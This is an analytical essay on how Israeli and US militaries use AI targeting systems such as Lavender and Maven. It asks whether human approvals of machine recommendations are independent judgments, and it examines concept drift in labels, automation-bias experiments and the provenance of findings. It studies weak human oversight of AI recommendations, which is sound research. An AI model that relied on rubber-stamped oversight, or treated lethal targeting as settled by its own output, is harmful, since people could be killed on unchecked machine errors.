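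The same labels would also make tests misleading. Suppose engineers test two models on these 1,000 people. The first follows the old, wider rule perfectly and recommends all of them. Against the old labels, it has 100% precision and misses nobody, but its precision under the current rule is 80%. The second follows the current rule perfectly and recommends only the 800 who qualify under it. Against the old labels, it seems to miss a fifth of the targets. Engineers who relied on this test would choose the first model, which recommends 200 people whom the force has decided not to attack.

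Adding new labels helps slowly. Adding 1,000 correct positives labeled under the narrow rule lowers the share of positives that are wrong to 10%, and adding 4,000 instead lowers it to 4%. The force would need thousands of new human decisions to do this, and would need them again after the next change.

A wider rule can make old "not a target" labels wrong. When the Israeli army extended its targeting from senior commanders to all ranks, any existing labels for senior commanders remained valid. But if an analyst had earlier labelled a junior fighter "not a target" because of his rank, that label no longer matched the policy. A model trained on such labels would learn to exclude people the new policy was meant to include.

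In machine learning, this kind of change is called concept drift. The probability of a label *y* given a person's features *x* changes, so the same features now call for a different label. This differs from a change in the features themselves, such as when people under bombardment start to switch phones more often. Engineers often monitor incoming data for unusual patterns, which can reveal that people are behaving differently. That monitoring would miss a new rule of engagement, because the rule can change while everyone's calls, contacts and addresses stay the same.

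When an army issues a written order at 1 p.m. on a given day, it knows when its old labels began to go out of date. Engineers usually have to infer such concept drift from a model's falling accuracy. Informal changes are harder to trace because no document records them. A dozen officers told Kingsley that after 7 October some of their colleagues became less strict about following protocol.

### Storing the judgments separately

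The obvious remedy is to store the parts of the label separately. One field would hold the dated facts ("changed money for Hamas, 3 October"). Another would hold the legal classification and the standard used, such as the ICRC's guidance or the force's own directive. A third would record the version of the rules in force. A separate entry for each proposed strike would give the expected number of civilian deaths and the reason for any refusal. Engineers could then train a model on the facts alone and apply the law and the policy afterwards. When the policy changed, they would only have to recalculate who counted as a target.

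Recording the facts behind each label as well as the version of the rules would save more work than recording the version alone. The example above assumed that everyone labelled under the wider rule fell outside the narrow one, but analysts would probably have kept labelling ordinary fighters during the same weeks. Suppose they made 600 labels, of which only 200 depended on the wider rule. If the force had recorded only the version of the rules, it would have to reopen all 600 files or discard the labels. If it had also recorded the facts, it could find the 200 by searching for money changers and policemen.

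The dates matter because facts change too. Under the ICRC's guidance, a fighter who leaves the group and returns to civilian life regains his protection. Yet one of Abraham's sources, A., said officers could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". Six officers told Kingsley that the military's databases of suspected militants sometimes contained outdated information. A reader can't tell from an undated "Hamas fighter" entry whether it describes the man now or two years ago.

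The main objection is that analysts don't make these judgments separately. The word "operative" mixes a description of what someone does with a conclusion about his status. Policy can also influence what an analyst thinks he has found. Five officers told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. An analyst who is one target short may take an ambiguous phone call as proof of membership, and he would then record as fact a judgment that the quota influenced.

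Standards of proof varied as well. Some officers told Kingsley they would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three said that in other units a listing by Lavender was enough, though the military denies that this is its policy. The word "member" would mean different things in those units' records. It would be safer to store the evidence itself, such as the date and content of the call, so that someone could apply a different standard later.

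The way a force organises its work can make it easier or harder to separate identifying a target from deciding whether to attack it. Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article, pointed out that identifying a target is a distinct step that comes before estimating the harm to civilians. A force that follows this order could record the analyst's finding before anyone estimates that harm. But Cox also defended having intelligence and operations staff work closely together, so an analyst may know what colleagues want to strike while still working out who someone is. Elliott sees a greater danger in Fire Factory, another Israeli system, which the academics Mimran and Dahan describe as combining the development of a target with the analysis of how to attack it.

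Separate fields therefore can't guarantee that an analyst's factual findings are unaffected by policy. A force could measure the problem by giving two groups of analysts the same files but different rules, then comparing the facts they record. Recording the rule version and the reason for a refusal is much easier, because nobody has to separate factual judgments from policy judgments. An officer who turns down a strike because eight relatives are at home knows his reason and can write it down in a few seconds.

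## Has automation reduced the number of independent targeting decisions?

A force can store its analysts' findings separately from its policy only if the analysts still reach their own findings. An independent decision is one that a person makes from the evidence without seeing the model's output on that case. Independent decisions have very probably become a smaller share of all targeting decisions in Israel and the United States since software began proposing targets. Neither military publishes a count, so it is not known whether the absolute number has fallen.

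### More decisions, fewer of them independent

The claim that machines have replaced human decisions can mean that people make fewer decisions, that people's own decisions are a smaller share of the total, that people put less time and evidence into each one, or that fewer people could do the work without the software. Any of these can change without the others. Suppose ten analysts have 400 working hours a week between them, and building a case from the evidence takes four hours, so they can build 100 cases a week.

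| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts able to build a case unaided | 10 | 6 |
| Independent decisions a week, at 4 hours each | 100 | 50 |
| Recommendations reviewed a week, at 12 minutes each | 0 | 1,000 |
| All human decisions a week | 100 | 1,050 |
| Independent share | 100% | about 5% |

In this invented case, people make ten times as many decisions as before but half as many independent ones. A spokesman could correctly say that humans are deciding more than ever, and a critic could correctly say that the software has displaced human judgment. If the software then failed, the six analysts who can still work unaided would manage 60 decisions a week, not 100.

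### What changed in Unit 8200

The fullest account of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. The unit had long kept a "target bank", a list of people and infrastructure with their precise locations. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in February 2021, and other intelligence leaders believed that machine learning could make this much faster. Explaining the idea, one former military official asked what would happen if you "trained AI to imitate the work of the targeting officer".

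Sariel had already set out the reasoning in the book he wrote during a sabbatical in 2019. He wanted to "blast open" the human bottleneck that slowed targeting in wartime, and he predicted that technology could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years. There is no public record of how many such analysts the unit lost. But three people told Dwoskin that under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several commanders who seemed resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.

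One person said that by October 2023, 60% of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technical roles, twice as many as a decade earlier. If this means that the technical share doubled from 30%, the non-technical share fell from 70% to 40%. But if the unit grew by 75% over the decade, the number of non-technical staff would have stayed the same. The unit did grow over a longer period. The London Review of Books describes it as small and obscure twenty years ago and now the largest in the army, with several thousand personnel. The 60% figure is therefore clearer evidence of a change in what the unit valued than of a loss of analysts.

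The loss of Arabic specialists matters more for independent decisions, because someone who cannot understand an intercepted call has to rely on the software's interpretation. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and one system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. Two people told Dwoskin that an audit of a language-processing tool had found it less accurate than a human officer.

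Two former senior commanders blamed the focus on AI for Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October. They spoke after the attack, when former commanders had reason to find fault with a successor's reforms. But according to the London Review of Books, Michael Milshtein, who headed military intelligence's department for Palestinian affairs until 2018, and the former general Itzhak Brik had both warned before the attack that spending on surveillance technology was eroding traditional intelligence skills. Researchers have measured such a loss of skill among doctors, but no one has published a measurement of it among intelligence analysts.

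### Less evidence and less time

Israeli rules originally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a prediction from Lavender. Two people told Dwoskin that the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all. Another person described checking only that the target was male, as officers had told Abraham, although some of the same people may have spoken to both reporters.

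Even under the original rule, analysts' decisions stopped being independent once Lavender began selecting whose files they opened. "You start with Lavender, and then you do the intelligence work," one person explained, so analysts knew the machine's answer before they looked for evidence. Two human sources could still have exposed a mistake, so dropping them made mistakes much less likely to be found.

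Reviews of recommendations from Lavender and Habsora took from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them had reviewed recommendations for eight hours a day, they would have had 2,400 hours a day, enough for 480 reviews at five hours each or 48,000 at three minutes each. Reviewing the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would have taken them 77 days at the slower pace and less than one day at the faster one. Actual capacity was lower, because not everyone at the centre was a reviewer. Because the range of review times is so wide, the size of the staff is weak evidence of how careful the reviews were, and the investigation does not report how many took close to three minutes and how many close to five hours.

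The number of people involved in choosing targets may even have risen. A reservist whom the London Review of Books calls David volunteered for a unit that did "passive surveillance" and had no part in targeting. When the war began, the army converted it into a targeting unit, and his team drew up lists for the air force from the people it had been watching, many of whom had no role in Hamas's military operations. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said.

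Software also took over judgments about civilian casualties. A soldier told Dwoskin that his unit had to estimate these for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby mobile tower with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result suggested that a building was no more than 25% occupied, the system showed green and the building could go to a commander. The soldier pointed out that this method missed people whose phones had no power and children who had no phones. He said that in the past the military might have called people to check whether they were home, which was slower but more accurate.

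### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

The best-known figure for Israeli target production comes from Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until early 2023. He told the newspaper site Ynet that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine, once activated, produced 100 a day. The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to 30 June 2023, before the war. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that he was talking about the operation of May 2021 and comparing rates of target production, not of strikes or authorisations to kill.

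Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day, if sustained for a year, would be 730 times the old rate. In a lecture about the same operation, Colonel Yoav gave a figure of 200 new targets in ten days instead of almost a year, which is roughly a 36-fold increase. The two men may have been describing different tools or kinds of target. Kochavi may also have generalised from one good day, since in one version of the quotation the machine "produced 100 targets in one day". The increase was large on either account, but the two accounts differ by a factor of about 20.

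Kochavi's figures do not show that analysts stopped producing their own 50 targets a year. If they continued while the machine added 100 a day, the number of independent decisions would have stayed the same, and their share would have fallen to about one in 730. The machine may also have proposed targets that no analyst would have had time to find. Noah Sylvia of RUSI says in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that the Israeli air force ran out of targets in both 2014 and 2021, and built up a bank of tens of thousands for the next war. Such a shortage is a reason to automate target production, whether or not the air force also wants fewer analysts.

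Some larger figures are of little use because they may not count targets. Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta u dvije godine rata* relays a Guardian report on a slide from the Israeli arms company Elbit, which credited an army command system called Tzayad with 850,000 "real-time intel targets" between October 2023 and the end of 2025, or more than 1,000 a day. Elbit denied that the figure counted actual enemy targets and said it covered general activity in the system. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, said in response to the slide that properly vetting even 50 targets a day is difficult. If he is right, even 100 a day would have been hard to review carefully unless the military added many reviewers.

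### Maven's output and staff

The American figures are just as hard to reconcile. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays an estimate from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven. She says the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. That would be 24,000 a day. "Processing" a target may involve more work than recommending one, but neither Manson nor Whitworth has published a definition.

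Actual strikes were far fewer. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. It also cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. If Maven was processing 5,000 targets a day at that time, at least nine in ten did not lead to a strike that day. Analysts may have rejected them, or the force may have lacked aircraft or not reached them. Only the rejections would be evidence of human judgment, and the published numbers don't separate them from the other cases.

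Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round to the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This second-hand account of one man's experience does not establish whether such quick approvals carry any information about the targets, but it does show that a person can record many decisions in a short time without making any of them independently.

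In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says the system's developers told her that their decision cycle originally involved humans at six points. Maven replaced them at three and gave them a supervisory role at one, apparently leaving two unchanged. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, when a commander still made the final decision to strike. Total human involvement may still have grown. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before. A hundred strikes with six human steps each would involve 600 steps, while 1,000 strikes with two each would involve 2,000, plus another 1,000 that someone supervised.

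The most widely repeated staffing comparison comes from Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. She writes that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. But the 20 worked in exercises, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets, not in a war. Probasco also doesn't break down what the 2,000 did, so it is unclear how many made targeting decisions and how many moved data between systems. Tech Brew later retold the comparison as if about 20 people had done this work in Iran, but her study can't support that because it appeared about 18 months before that war.

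Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, has claimed a smaller reduction in manpower. According to Hvylya, which relays a report in The Economist, he said on a podcast that staff had used the system to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. Planning a war is a broader task than finding urgent targets, so a tenth and a hundredth could both be accurate.

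The time available for each decision depends on staffing. An article in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each, but this assumes that one person decided every case in turn. Twenty people working eight hours each would have almost ten minutes per target, and 2,000 people would have 16 hours. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. The 86-second figure therefore measures the pace of the strikes and doesn't show how long anyone spent on a file.

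### The revised American doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The latest public edition is from 2018, but Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and The Straits Times carried its report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The new doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates an action. A new chapter on the future of targeting forecasts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

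A force can record a human decision every time a person initiates an action, but if that person only monitors actions, it can record one only when he intervenes. If he stops one action out of 100, the database holds one human judgment. He may have agreed with some of the other 99 actions and been looking at something else during others, but the database would not distinguish between these cases.

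The doctrine also expects AI to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. An analyst would otherwise do this by consulting a second source, so AI could automate the check as well as the suggestion. It could also catch errors that a tired analyst would miss. The doctrine cautions that the military must avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking", and that commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. The chapter is about the future, so it is evidence of what the Pentagon is preparing for, not of how it chose targets in Iran.

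Whitworth said that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews. He said "no human hands" would take part in that particular product, and he wanted to extend the approach beyond targeting. A commander could still base a decision on such a report, but no analyst would have judged its contents first.

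### The case that people still decide

Officials in both countries deny that machines have taken over targeting decisions. The IDF points to its rules, which call for an analyst to examine a target independently and an officer to approve it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. These statements concern who has the authority to approve a strike. Both can be true even if independent decisions have become rare, because approving a recommendation is also a decision.

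A stronger argument is that much of the software's work replaces no human decisions, because it searches images that nobody would have looked at. CSIS notes that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. In Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, an interviewee named Kochav makes the same point, saying that a human being "simply cannot do" the work of finding targets across a country as large as Iran. In his view, AI "does not replace humans" but helps them stay focused.

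More recommendations can also mean more work for reviewers. Lyngaas writes that the military needed more people to review and approve potential targets as the amount of data grew, drawing on remarks by Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025. CSIS says that analysts are still responsible for validating the labels that Maven's software produces.

Automation might even give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who handled one case in a ten-hour shift would spend 18 minutes analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the analyst could spend an hour on each of ten cases, or 12 minutes on each of 50. CSIS attributes a tenfold increase to computer vision,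 and an unnamed official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster again, which would make the total increase fiftyfold. So whether people think more or less about each target depends on how much of the time saved a force spends on additional targets.

### No public count

Neither military has published how many analysts it employs on targeting, how many cases they decide without a model, or how those numbers have changed. CSIS writes that precise data on the situation before Maven are not public, so outsiders have no baseline. The available totals don't measure any of these. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official for a user count about five times the 20,000 reported in May 2025, but a user may be a planner or a commander who never judges whether something is a target. Manson told Hendrix that to judge whether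 people vet targets adequately, the public would need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target.

The Israeli military may not have had its own count of independent targeting decisions. Former senior officials told Dwoskin that the daily reports to commanders did not distinguish human analysts' findings from those of algorithms. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, so some record existed, but it did not reach the commanders. "Everything was treated as the same," one former official said, and he was not sure that the person writing a report knew the difference either.

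## Does approving a machine's recommendation count as an independent judgment?

Mixing analysts' findings with machine output in one report would do little harm if an approval were as informative as a finding an analyst reached alone. An approval adds information only if reviewers are more likely to approve a recommendation when it is right than when it is wrong. Independence is a stricter requirement. Among people whose true status is the same, the reviewer's answer must not vary with the machine's output.

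### What an approval adds

The likelihood ratio expresses how much information an approval adds:

likelihood ratio = P(approve | right) ÷ P(approve | wrong).

The likelihood ratio of an approval is the chance that a reviewer approves a right recommendation divided by the chance that he approves a wrong one. Multiplying the pre-review odds that the recommendation is right by this ratio gives the odds after he approves it. If the ratio is 1, his approval doesn't change the odds.

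Suppose 90% of recommendations are right, as the officers said of Lavender. A careful reviewer approves 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so he is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.17, times as likely to approve a right recommendation as a wrong one. His approval raises the odds that a recommendation is right from 9 to 1 to 28.5 to 1, or 96.6%. Another reviewer checks only that the target is male. If the armed group has no women, every right recommendation passes this check. If 95% of the wrong ones pass too, the ratio is about 1.05, and approval raises confidence from 90% to only about 90.5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations and adds a reviewer who distrusts the machine and rejects half of its recommendations at random.

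| Reviewer | Right ones approved (of 900) | Wrong ones approved (of 100) | Likelihood ratio | Share of approved cases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 855 | 30 | 3.17 | 96.6% |
| Checks only that the target is male | 900 | 95 | 1.05 | 90.5% |
| Rejects half at random | 450 | 50 | 1 | 90% |

The result for the male-only check depends heavily on the invented 95%. If half of the wrong recommendations named women, the check would stop 50 of them, and 94.7% of the approved cases would be right. But a model that learned from a list of men probably flags few women, so a result lower than 94.7% is more realistic.

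Rejections also carry information, but they are poor labels for civilians. The careful reviewer rejects 115 recommendations, of which 70 are wrong and 45 are right. Counting refusals unrelated to the target's identity would make these labels even less reliable.

Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations with so little scrutiny that wrong ones pass almost as often as right ones. A long run of approvals, like that of the army targeter whom Katrina Manson described to GZERO Media, does not prove rubber-stamping, because the machine may have been right each time. Proof can come from comparing the number of approvals with the number of correct recommendations. If only 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right and reviewers approve 995, they must have approved at least 95 of the 100 wrong ones. This calculation requires an approval rate, which neither the Israeli nor the US military has published,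 and a measure of how often the machine is right that does not come from approvals.

### Why good use of advice can make a bad label

An approval can be informative without being independent. Suppose an analyst would mistake 10% of a group of civilians for members if she worked alone, but 30% if she knew the machine had flagged them. Her approvals still help to separate right recommendations from wrong ones, but some of them only repeat the machine's answer. Nobody can tell how many from a database of approvals alone, because it contains only cases the machine flagged. Someone would have to compare her answers in those cases with her answers in similar cases where the machine gave a different output or none.

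Depending on the machine in this way isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the analyst knows that the machine is right nine times out of ten, and she finds new evidence that is three times as likely if the man is a civilian as if he is a member. The odds that he is a member fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should still think he is 75% likely to be one. If her standard is "more likely than not", she approves, and her reasoning is sound. But the database now holds a human label of "member" for him, even though all the evidence she found herself suggested he was a civilian. A commander who wants the best decision should want her to take the machine into account, but an engineer who wants to check the machine needs to know what her own evidence suggested.

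Independent judgments can also be unreliable. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays interviews that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. One veteran said that the military brought in reservists who had never served in intelligence to look for minor targets, and that anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook "was marked as a target". These reservists may never have seen a machine's score, so their judgments could be entirely independent of Lavender and still be weak evidence of who was a fighter.

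### Twenty seconds, or an independent examination

In Abraham's article, the officer B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked the target's sex, which he said doesn't take long to tell from a voice, because the army assumed that Lavender had probably made a mistake if it flagged a woman. This check could catch a phone that a Hamas member had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, which B. described as a common error.

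B. said that staff stopped checking for the machine's errors after finding it was usually right. The machine's accuracy is a reason to trust it, but doesn't show what the reviewers contributed. If B.'s account is accurate, he was about as likely to approve a wrong recommendation as a right one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and "zero added value" was only a slight exaggeration.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says analysts must independently examine Habsora's suggestions "in light of the sources the suggestion is based on" and consider additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant".

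"Independently" here seems to mean that the analyst is free to reject the machine's suggestion, not that he forms a view before seeing it. An analyst who follows the procedure exactly therefore knows the machine's answer from the start, and his approval may not be independent in the statistical sense. His approval could still be far more informative than a 20-second check, because he is supposed to look for reasons the suggestion might be wrong.

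In a footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) side with the military, writing that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They cite Dwoskin's investigation, which supports them only in part. The version in the NZ Herald describes both checks of only the target's sex and reviews lasting from three minutes to five hours. Practice probably varied with the unit, the week and the rank of the target. One of Abraham's sources argued that verifying a target was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. If practice did vary, no single likelihood ratio could describe all Israeli approvals.

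### A careful reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence

In a more ordinary case, between B.'s check and a fresh investigation, an analyst takes her time but works from the file that the software assembled. She can notice that a score rests on a few innocent phone calls, but not that the phone changed hands if nothing in the file shows it.

Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from faulty data that also appear in the file, and the other 40 arise because the software misread good data. The analyst catches none of the 60 and 90% of the 40, so she approves 64 wrong recommendations. If she also approves 95% of the right ones, her likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.5, and 93% of the cases she approves are right.

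A second, equally careful analyst with the same file hardly helps. He catches most of the four misreadings that she missed, but the 60 cases of faulty data pass again, and the share of correct cases among those both approve stays at about 93%. Treating the two approvals as independent and multiplying the ratios would give about 95%. Hiding the machine's score from both analysts would not solve this, because the errors are in the evidence.

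In one example from Dwoskin's investigation, soldiers obtained photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A soldier said the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was corroborating that these people were still active members. A match confirms that the man in the house is the one in the database, but it adds no evidence that he should be listed.

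The IDF says that its tools focus analysts on information likely to be relevant to their research. This saves time and may bring up facts an analyst would have missed, but it also means that software influences what she reads. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related failure, the "triage trap", in which the system has already filtered out the competing hypotheses and shows a commander a single "best" target. The commentary distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which he sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In a triage trap, his approval may be reasonable given what is on his screen. The IDF's rule on additional sources could protect against this, but only if analysts look for those sources when the file already seems convincing.

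### Experiments on soldiers and civilians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own search and judgment. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. Researchers can measure both if they know the right answers and sometimes give people wrong advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only some of the features clearly. They gave an answer, received advice in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random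 and came from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. People who got everything right during practice changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got everything wrong.

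These rates count good and bad changes together, so they don't measure automation bias on their own. The share of changes that ended in the right answer comes closer to measuring discernment. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9%. When the analysis included only trials where the advice was wrong and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as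 often when the instructions called the adviser well tested, whereas the description made little difference to the civilians.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the US military. The experiment is consistent with this but did not test training directly. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing between two options. Adjusting for practice scores partly accounts for this difference, but it can't account for other differences between the groups, such as the three years between the surveys or people's reasons for joining the army.

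The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were more prone to distrust than to automation bias. These figures probably exaggerate the distrust. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. With two possible answers and random advice, this should happen in about half of all trials. The cadets should have had roughly 520 easier trials with AI advice, and so about 260 contradictions, but the reported total is 516. That total therefore seems to include cadets who were right at first and had no reason to switch because the AI's advice matched their answer. The coding would have counted them as rejecting correct advice.

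The most directly relevant study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting aid. According to its abstract, quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's output reduced that aversion. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a researcher on what appears to be the same study says it found no evidence of automation bias "in this context". The researcher cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations, and sees a deeper risk in the pace and scale at which such systems produce targets.

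This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers automatically obey a machine. It is weaker evidence that their approvals would make good labels, because people can distrust a machine without being able to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. The reviewer in the table who rejects half of all recommendations at random shows strong aversion, but his approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1. Explanations could also make people accept more recommendations without making them better at recognising the wrong ones. Someone who rejects a strike because it would kill many civilians may still agree with the machine about who the target is.

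People can also die when operators wrongly distrust a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The error rates in the aircraft task probably underestimate those of people reviewing Lavender's recommendations, for three reasons. Participants answered before they saw any advice, so reluctance to change their minds protected them from wrong advice. Lavender's reviewers started from the machine's answer, so the same reluctance would have made them more likely to accept it. The experimental advice was wrong about half the time, while Lavender was reportedly wrong one time in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently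 accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The easier rounds also gave participants enough visual information to check the answer, but a file on a suspected militant may not contain enough.

There is a more basic reason these experiments can't settle the dispute about Gaza. Automation bias is a fault in individual judgment, but Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm too much could also cause bad results. Abraham's sources say the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer with no automation bias would still have approved nearly every man on the list if his instructions were to check only for women.

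### When nobody knows who made the judgment

Provenance is the record of whether a judgment came from a human, a machine, or a human who had seen the machine's output. One of the former officials who spoke to Dwoskin said the Israeli military's daily reports to senior commanders lacked this record, which made findings difficult to evaluate.

A commander who isn't told where each finding came from can count the same evidence twice. Suppose he thinks a man is equally likely to be a member of an armed group or not. He then reads two findings, each nine times as likely if the man is a member as if he isn't. If the findings are independent, the odds that the man is a member rise to 81 to 1. If one is a machine's score and the other is an analyst's approval that added nothing to it, the odds are only 9 to 1. A commander who treats that approval as independent will expect to be wrong in one case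 out of 82, but will be wrong in one out of ten.

Unit 8200's older rule required two independent sources for each entry in the target bank and was meant to prevent mistakes of this kind. The rule works only if someone can tell where each finding came from. If an analyst's note began as a recommendation from Lavender, the note and Lavender's score are not two independent sources.

Engineers have the same difficulty when they collect labels. Suppose a database contains 1,000 entries marked "member, confirmed by analyst". Analysts reached 400 of them from the evidence alone and approved the other 600 in seconds on a machine's recommendation. Unless the database records which are which, engineers have to give all 1,000 the same weight, which will be too much for the quick approvals or too little for the independent judgments. The difference is easy to record at the time but may be impossible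 to recover later, since an analyst who reviewed dozens of cases a day will not remember which ones he studied.

The name of the person who approved a target is not enough to show that the person made an independent judgment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Reviewers may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how the recommendation arose. A useful record would therefore include what the reviewer saw, in what order, and how long the review took.

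### How much weight an approval deserves

Approvals can't be used as the correct answers in a test of the model that made the recommendations. The model's true precision is 90% with either reviewer in the table, but an engineer who counted every approved case as correct would calculate 88.5% with the careful reviewer and 99.5% with the one who checks only that the target is a man.

Approvals can be useful training labels if engineers treat them as uncertain. They could label a case that the careful reviewer approved as 96.6% likely to be a member, instead of certain. Most of that figure comes from the machine's own 90%, and the reviewer adds only a likelihood ratio of 3.17. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, his approval provides about 22 times as much evidence as the male-only check.

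To use such a weight, a force has to measure how often its reviewers approve wrong recommendations, and wrong recommendations are rare. Suppose it investigates 300 cases thoroughly and finds 30 wrong recommendations, nine of which the reviewers had approved. It would estimate that reviewers approve 30% of wrong recommendations, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. If they approve 95% of right recommendations, their likelihood ratio could be from about 2 to 7. The force would need several hundred wrong recommendations to narrow this range much, and it would have to measure again if reviewers had less time or a different definition of membership.

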